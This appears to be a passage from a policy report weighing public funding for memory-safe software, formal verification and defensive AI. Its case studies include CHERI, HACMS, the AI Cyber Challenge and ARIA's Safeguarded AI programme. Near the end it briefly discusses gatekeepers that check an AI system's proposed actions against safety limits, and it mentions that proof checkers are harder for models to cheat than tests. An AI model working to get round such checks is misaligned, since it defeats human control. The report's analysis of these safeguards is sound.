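The best way to estimate what would have happened without public support is to find a similar project that had none. Microsoft's Midori, which ran from 2007 to 2014, is fairly similar to Cyclone and Rust. Its engineers set out to build a commercial operating system in a safer version of the language C#. Goodwin reports that features developed for Midori later appeared in C# itself, including a way to handle parts of an array safely.

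Midori suggests that a large company would have pursued safe systems programming without a government's help. It also shows that private research projects are often influential without having many users, so Cyclone's lack of users isn't a sign that public funding failed. However, the comparison is imperfect because Midori's engineers drew on much of the same academic research, and one important contributor was a student of Dan Grossman, who had worked on Cyclone.

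Arm and Apple brought memory tagging to market because it fitted existing phones, which suggests that phone makers would have improved memory protection without CHERI. Codasip, a European company, offered a CHERI processor design for other firms to build into chips. According to DSIT's study, it did so outside the British programme, mainly to be first in the market for memory-safe hardware. But Codasip would have had no CHERI design to sell without research that the American and British governments had funded.

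Google's own project and the AI companies' newer models explain the pace of AI bug-finding since 2025 better than the government contest does, although they do not explain why Microsoft's system works the way it does.

### When a demonstration changes what people believe

A public program can also matter by showing that something is possible. Andrew Carney, who ran the AI Cyber Challenge, told The Record (2025) that it had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible". Many people may well have felt that way, but a company changing its plans would be good evidence of this effect. Google's decision to test SQLite is one small example.

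HACMS is another example. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says that Boeing's engineers believed their helicopter was immune to cyberattack until the red team broke in. The attack corrected this dangerous belief before anyone had formally verified any new code. A good red team could have done this without formal methods, so the testing deserves the credit.

DARPA says that HACMS began a "revolution" in practical formal methods, though in a footnote it attributes the change to faster processors, better proof software, more automation and the decision to write programs together with their proofs. HACMS made some of these advances useful on real vehicles, but others came from decades of work elsewhere.

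### Why adoption was slow

High cost, existing code, weak demand, poor tools and too little money for transition could each explain slow adoption. These explanations lead to different predictions, so the cases can help distinguish between them.

If money and effort were the main obstacles, versions that need less of them should spread much faster. This fits formal verification, where Facebook's quick automatic checks became part of daily work while full proofs stayed rare. It also fits CHERI to some extent, since DSIT's study puts a Morello board at about $10,000 and a small board called Sonata at £300 to £400, and reports growing interest in the cheaper boards. But that interest could also be because small devices have less old code.

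The difficulty of changing existing code explains more of the cases than any other factor. Rust has done best in new Android code, and CHERI's most promising product is a self-contained security chip. Phone makers preferred memory tagging, which lets most old apps run unchanged. C programmers had to change a twelfth of their code to use Cyclone, a language with no large company behind it, and few did. Existing code explains less about the fate of the Orange Book's top grade, since Honeywell and Digital blamed a shortage of buyers.

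Weak demand is the best explanation for those systems. It also fits CHERI, because the British programme showed that the technology worked but had trouble making a business case. According to DSIT's study, the funding was also too small to attract large companies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about DARPA's research in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015). Among ten randomly chosen programs, the two most important factors in successful transition were military or commercial demand and a link to an area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually present when a program started.

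Poor tools held back Ada in its first years, and DARPA still lists unpolished software and a steep learning curve among the drawbacks of formal methods. The contest systems' dependence on Microsoft's cloud is another clear example of a tooling problem. But better tools help mainly when people already want the technology. Ada had a good free compiler by 1997 and still did not spread much.

The explanation that too little money went to transition, meaning moving research into use, fits HACMS fairly well, since many of its follow-up studies ended as reports. GAO found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and gave its program managers little training in it. The Pentagon rejected GAO's three recommendations, and GAO closed them all with no action taken. Wallach similarly says there is not enough money to rewrite old software.

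CHERI is evidence against relying on this explanation alone. Britain paid for boards, software and industrial trials, and private investment was ahead of a £50 million target for 2023, but few products followed. This may change, since chips take years to develop, but so far funding for the transition has not made up for weak demand.

### How reliable are these comparisons?

The nine cases in this report are too few for statistical analysis, and the selection is biased toward cases that people wrote about. GAO's random sample avoided that bias, but it included only ten programs, drawn from all of DARPA's work rather than just software security.

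Official success rates are not a good substitute. GAO could not calculate a reliable transition rate for 150 DARPA programs completed between 2010 and 2014 because DARPA had defined and recorded transition inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a program that was counted as "follow-on development" although its funding had ended, until GAO reclassified it as a failure to transition. An earlier GAO review found that other Pentagon schemes for moving technology into use reported success for over 70% of projects. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organisations such as test centres for more development, and most schemes did not track what happened next.

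Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the findings. RustBelt's team wrote the project's final report, Microsoft measured its own bug-finder, and DARPA says HACMS tools have reached government and industry but doesn't name the users. DSIT's study was more independent, but only 14 people answered its survey, and the study warns that surveys promoted through CHERI's own network can exaggerate awareness.

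These errors could also understate governments' influence. The seL4 Foundation says that many users of its kernel cannot be named, and some of them may be military. HACMS could therefore have had more influence than the public record shows.

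## What do these cases imply for funding defensive AI?

HACMS is now a precedent for public spending on defensive AI. The cases best support public spending on work that no company would fund, but AI companies are already paying for better bug-finders. Governments would probably achieve more by paying for maintainers' time, written specifications and the installation of patches.

### The argument for speeding up defences

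Governments subsidise low-emission technologies so that they replace dirtier ones sooner. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the same approach for other risks. A funder would try to change the order in which related technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase a risk or advancing those that reduce it. A risk-reducing technology may defend people against a dangerous one, make it safer or replace it. In software, a firewall defends old C programs, CHERI makes them safer to run, and Rust replaces C.

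The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out the idea, including in his book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink and colleagues wanted to bring it to a wider policy audience and work out when it is practical. It is practical only if someone can predict what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. In an earlier abstract for *Differential technology development* (2022), they add that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters here because attackers already use AI.

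The aim of funding defensive AI is to shorten the time between a threat and the protection against it. Suppose criminals will get a new kind of hacking tool in 2029, and water companies will get controllers that resist it in 2034. A program that brings the controllers forward by three years cuts the dangerous period from five years to two. But if the research also gives criminals their tool two years earlier, the dangerous period lasts four years, only one year less than without the program.

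Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a similar idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and returned to it in *d/acc* (2025). Buterin wants technology that favours defence without giving more power to a central authority. By that standard, Rust and seL4, which anyone may use, are better than a powerful model that one company provides only to chosen defenders. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he argued that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity.

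Washington think tanks have made related proposals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) calls for AI research funding that favours cyber defence. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends funding provable security and live patching, which repairs a program while it runs.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. Some of them expect AI to reach human level within about three years and to go far beyond it three years later. Good technology would then arrive too late unless governments also slowed the dangerous kind. Past steering efforts strengthen this objection, since most of the technologies in the previous section's table took eight to sixteen years to reach a product. A funder who expects very powerful AI soon should therefore spend mainly on spreading protections that already work.

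### What GAO found in November 2026

Defenders have used some kinds of AI for decades, according to GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). They now also use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to look for flaws in source code and sort through large amounts of information about their networks. The experts GAO consulted described many obstacles. The tools cost money, too few people know how to use them, and fitting them into existing systems is complicated. Generative AI can also give attackers new ways to break into systems.

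GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert review, reached the same conclusion. A hospital buying a defensive tool can therefore compare prices but not quality, like the used-car buyer in Akerlof's model. Public tests like those from TRACTOR and the AI Cyber Challenge would help, provided someone keeps adding flaws that are new to the models.

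GAO lists 16 policy options without recommending any. Only three concern research, while seven concern how organisations choose and control AI tools, for instance by checking their output, requiring a person to approve important actions and keeping a simpler backup in case the AI fails. This emphasis fits the history of HACMS and CHERI, whose technology worked long before many people used it.

Better bug-finding can do little against some attacks. In one of GAO's examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw.

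### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has a programme that aims to use AI to extend what HACMS achieved. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Kathleen Fisher, who presented HACMS to bidders in 2012, is now ARIA's chief executive.

The programme has already changed direction. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees. ARIA set aside £18 million for one non-profit to develop the machine learning the plan would need.

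In November 2025 it cancelled that part. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives another reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, which is that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

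That same month ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity. In the call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), it planned to fund three to six teams, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build important pieces of software and prove their main security properties. The projects run in eight-week cycles:

1. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks.
2. An independent red team attacks it for one week and reports what it found.
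3. The two sides' results go into a week of review, when the team and ARIA choose the next target.

The HACMS red team had six weeks for each attack. ARIA's testers can watch the work throughout and will use AI, which may make up for some of the difference. The short cycles are a sensible answer to the problem that ended the first plan, because they let ARIA choose harder targets as the models improve. ARIA expects teams to budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. The two experts who verified xv6 spent under $3,000 on AI subscriptions in 102 days, so ARIA is either planning for much larger systems or leaving a wide margin.

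ARIA argues that software security can fundamentally favour defenders. If a proof shows that a program always stays within the behaviour its specification allows, attackers have no flaws to exploit. The argument doesn't cover phishing, faulty settings or compromised suppliers, among other things. ARIA estimates that the kind of attack it hopes to prevent accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a solution would be worth a trillion pounds a year or more. The trillion-pound figure relies on a rough projection of global losses and is a poor guide to what a £20 million funding call can achieve. ARIA is more careful about proofs, and acknowledges in the call that a specification may be incomplete or omit a real method of attack.

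ARIA now accepts applications on a rolling basis, but it has not yet announced the teams it chose in the first round. It is too early to judge the results.

### Pay the first users

Many of the HACMS follow-up studies ended as reports, and the ten DARPA programs that GAO reviewed in 2015 suggest that funders should look for a customer at the start. A funder can do this by naming a first user before work begins and reserving money for that user's costs, such as certification and training. ARIA has taken a step in this direction by judging applicants partly on whether they can bring their work into large-scale use, and it may give more money to teams that come close to doing so.

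Dalrymple's favourite early target was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This is a good choice because existing code has slowed adoption in most of the cases so far, and operators could put the firewall in front of old equipment without rewriting the software inside it.

Few products have followed Britain's spending on CHERI, which is a reason not to expect too much from this advice. But most of that money helped engineers try the technology, rather than covering the extra cost of each chip or guaranteeing a manufacturer any sales. An agency that wanted secure controllers in water plants could share the cost of the first few thousand, which would give chip makers a reason to produce them.

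Looking for demand also conflicts with looking for work that would not happen otherwise, because a product with eager, wealthy buyers rarely needs a subsidy. The best candidates for funding are protections that users want but can't afford, like a firewall for a small water company, or ones that help everybody a little, like a safer version of a shared library.

### Fund what AI companies leave to others

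AI companies can find thousands of flaws, but volunteers still have to decide what to do about many of them. A grant could pay the maintainer of a library like dnsmasq to spend two days a week on security, or pay someone to share the job. The Great Refactor includes such grants, though only as a small part of its budget.

Companies already pay for some of this work, as Anthropic does through its open-source fund, so public grants could replace private ones. A government can reduce this risk by starting with projects that no large company supports. It can also promise money for longer than a company might, since a company's priorities may change after a bad year.

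AI may also reduce the work itself. If models learn to check reports and write patches reliably, a maintainer will need less time for each report. But the number of reports has been rising, and someone still has to decide whether a change suits the project and take responsibility for it. Grants that pay for a maintainer's time are useful whether or not AI reduces the work, because the maintainer can spend the hours on whatever is delaying the project.

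Specifications are another neglected part. In a 2025 test that ARIA cites, general models received 12,504 ready-made specifications and tried to write programs that provably met them. They succeeded for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% of those in Lean. Current models would do better, but a higher score would not help with programs that have no specification. Ammann expects human attention to shift towards specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

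A public agency could pay experts to write and review specifications for common components, such as file formats, encryption libraries and the messages that industrial controllers exchange. Every company that uses a component would benefit from its specification, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Large firms write specifications for their own systems, and AI can draft more. Someone independent should still review them, because proving that code meets a specification does not reveal mistakes in the specification.

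Patches also have to be installed. The FBI removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to an intrusion, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Defense*. A fix was available, and neither a better bug-finder nor a faster clearinghouse like Gold Eagle would have made the contractor install it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues for a national effort that includes local operators and aims to deploy patches as well as find flaws.

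A government could pay a regional team to test and install updates on many similar systems for operators such as a town's water company with no security staff. Paying to install patches may reward organisations for neglecting their own job. That objection is fair for a large contractor, which the customer can replace, but less convincing for these small operators. CSET's live patching would help where equipment can't stop for an update.

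### Make the prize depend on reuse

The AI Cyber Challenge required finalists to publish their code but did not require that other people be able to run it. DARPA and ARPA-H offered each finalist $200,000 to adapt its system for critical infrastructure. The total for seven teams, $1.4 million, is about 6% of the prizes and development money that Trail of Bits lists. A future contest could hold back a much larger share, perhaps a third of each prize, until an independent engineer has installed the system on ordinary computers and reproduced some of its results.

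Stricter rules would take up the teams' time and may matter less than they seem to. Microsoft gained the winning team's knowledge by hiring people from the team, while the published code went mostly unused. But a small open-source project can't afford to hire such people, so usable code matters more to it.

The code will also become outdated, so a prize should favour parts that remain useful when the model changes, such as harnesses, tests and a standard way to pass crash reports between tools. Prompts tailored to a 2025 model will become outdated sooner.

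ARIA makes a reasonable compromise. It expects its general proof tools to be open source or under similarly permissive terms, but lets teams that build applications keep some of their work private, since selling a product may be the best way to spread it. But Ammann lists the maintenance, documentation and governance of the open-source tools after 2027 as an unsolved problem. OpenSSF took on OSS-CRS only after the contest had ended, whereas ARIA still has time to arrange a host for its tools in advance.

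### Use purchasing rules where the government is a large buyer

The Orange Book's top grades failed because too few customers wanted them, and the Ada mandate did not spread the language far beyond fields like defence and aviation. A purchasing rule for defensive AI therefore makes most sense for weapons, military networks and systems that agencies commission for themselves. The Pentagon could require a memory-safety certificate or a proof for a new drone, as Shull's ladder suggests. It would also have to reject drones that lack one, whereas it often accepted software that wasn't written in Ada.

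The Orange Book's C2 class is an exception, since it required little more than what vendors already sold. Governments could set similarly modest requirements for AI products, such as a record of the tests passed by every AI-written patch. A vendor could add this feature once and offer it to all its customers.

This still leaves most of the software market untouched, but laws can reach further. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers regardless of who buys their products. Buterin suggests holding the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Cloud companies and power grid operators would then have a strong reason to pay for better security. The idea suits large operators much better than households, since the owner of a cheap router cannot inspect or repair its code.

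### General models can overtake special tools

CHERI took 16 years to reach a commercial chip, and its purpose stayed much the same during that time. ARIA's plan for specialised machine learning lasted less than two years. Dalrymple said ARIA would more likely than not have turned down every applicant for the £18 million. By then ARIA had paid for only the first phase, in which up to five teams spent three and a half months preparing full proposals.

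This weakens any comparison with the older programs. A five-year contract for a patching system may produce something worse than an agent that anyone can rent. Funders can protect themselves by paying in short stages and by buying things that become more useful as models improve, such as proof checkers. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use ARIA's tools to train their models, because a checker that requires a proof covering every case is harder to cheat than a set of tests. If they do, the next models will also be better at using those tools.

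Some work is worth funding now, even while AI is progressing rapidly. Certification, repairs to old equipment and staff training take years, and better models don't remove the need to start them.

### Bug-finders also help attackers

Rust and seL4 offer attackers very little, but a program that finds flaws also helps anyone who wants to exploit them. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars have debated for decades whether computer networks favour attackers, and seem to lean towards thinking that they do. CNAS argues that AI has historically helped defenders respond to new threats on a large scale, but that more autonomous models could change this.

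The National Academies expect attackers to benefit from AI first. An attacker can combine finding a flaw and building an exploit into a few quick steps, while defenders have to check alerts, agree on a response across several teams and repair systems while keeping them running. CNAS adds that unreliable models are more useful to attackers, who can better tolerate failures and collateral damage. For example, a criminal can keep retrying with an AI that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't accept a patching tool that breaks even one machine in ten.

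In the long run the advantage may shift to defenders, because they can see all of their own systems and attackers cannot. Governments may gain some time by restricting access to the most capable models, though the National Academies do not expect such limits to last as open models spread.

Funders should therefore ask how much each project would help attackers. Proofs, safe languages, and patch review and installation would help them little. Publishing a powerful system for finding flaws would help them more, which conflicts with the advice to make prize winners' work reusable. The conflict is smaller when attackers can already rent or download strong general models. Even so, contest organizers could publish patching tools and harnesses immediately and release the exploit-writing parts later, or only to approved users.

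### AI behaviour is harder to specify

These cases provide much less evidence about public funding for making AI systems themselves behave safely, because software security has unusually clear tests. A sanitizer stops the visitor program when a name runs past the end of the record. A specification can require that no name changes `is_admin`, and a proof can establish this for every possible name. A red team's attempt to fly the drone away also has a clear result.

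No similar statement exists for an AI assistant that should never help a burglar. A question about locks may come from a locksmith, a novelist or a thief, and the right answer depends on facts outside the program. The National Academies point out that generative AI lacks clear guarantees about its behaviour, so people can describe its outputs only in terms of probability. Red teams can test an assistant with thousands of questions, but passing doesn't show how it will respond to a question they haven't tried.

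The original Safeguarded AI plan offered a partial way around this. A gatekeeper would check that an AI system's proposed action met a safety limit, which for a power grid could be a range of voltages, without having to understand the AI system itself. Ammann's revised plan still includes systems of this kind, with a simpler backup controller in case the main one fails. Ammann also acknowledges that somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable and how to treat people who disagree, and a proof cannot settle those choices. HACMS is therefore a good precedent for controlling what an AI system can do to a machine, but it offers little guidance on giving the system good judgement.

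### Two ways to spend $100 million

Two hypothetical programs each have $100 million to spend over five years. One offers prizes for AI systems that patch open-source software, and the other pays maintainers. The table shows what would count as evidence at each stage of adoption.

| Stage | Prize for AI patching | Fund for maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Systems patch planted flaws in real software, as they did in 2025 | Paid maintainers clear their backlog of reports faster than before |
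| Piloted | Maintainers outside the contest use a winning system for several months | A few dozen projects receive grants and report their results |
| Shipped in products | A code-hosting service or security company offers the system to customers | The software that users install contains the extra fixes |
| Usual practice | Most maintainers leave the system on when nobody pays them to | Companies that depend on shared code routinely pay its maintainers |

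The prize would start further along because the AI Cyber Challenge has already shown that AI can patch software vulnerabilities. But AI companies will keep improving their patching tools with or without a government prize, so the prize would mainly make that progress happen sooner.

We can compare the two in maintainers' hours. Suppose the fund spends 10% on administration and pays $150,000 a year for each full-time maintainer. The remaining $90 million buys 600 years of work, or 960,000 hours at 1,600 hours a year. If companies and volunteers would have supplied half of these hours anyway, the fund adds 480,000 hours.

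The prize saves maintainers time they would otherwise spend writing fixes. In the earlier example, writing a fix took four hours and reviewing a correct patch took one, so each correct patch saves three hours. To match the fund, the prize would have to produce 160,000 correct patches that maintainers would not otherwise have received. The speed-up this requires depends on how many patches AI systems write.

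| Correct AI patches per year | How much sooner the prize must make them available |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 19 months |
| 500,000 | 4 months |
| 1 million | 2 months |

Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 high-severity flaws in about two months, a rate of about 60,000 a year, so the first row is a reasonable guess for the near future. A gain of 19 months seems unlikely in a field where general models overtook ARIA's plans in less than two years. If one patch in five is wrong and maintainers notice, the average saving falls to 2.2 hours, and the prize would need to gain 26 months instead of 19.

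The result depends heavily on how much of the maintainers' work would have happened without the fund. If 90% of it would have happened anyway, instead of half, the fund adds only 96,000 hours, and the prize could match that by gaining about four months. Choosing projects that nobody else supports therefore matters as much as the size of the grants.

Better private tools would also make the fund more valuable. Checking a report and writing a fix takes five hours, so 480,000 hours cover 96,000 reports. If each report arrives with a correct patch, the same hours cover 240,000. By contrast, a patching prize adds less as private tools improve.

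These hours do not measure security directly, because a fix in a widely used encryption library may prevent far more harm than a fix in an abandoned game. Neither program pays anyone to install the results, so it would make sense to reserve part of either budget for installation.

Both programs could also test their own effects. If more suitable projects apply than the fund can support, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare the backlogs of the winners and losers. The prize's organisers could test the new entries against the previous year's systems and an ordinary coding agent, using the same flaws and the same model for all of them. This would show how much the contestants' own work had improved the results.
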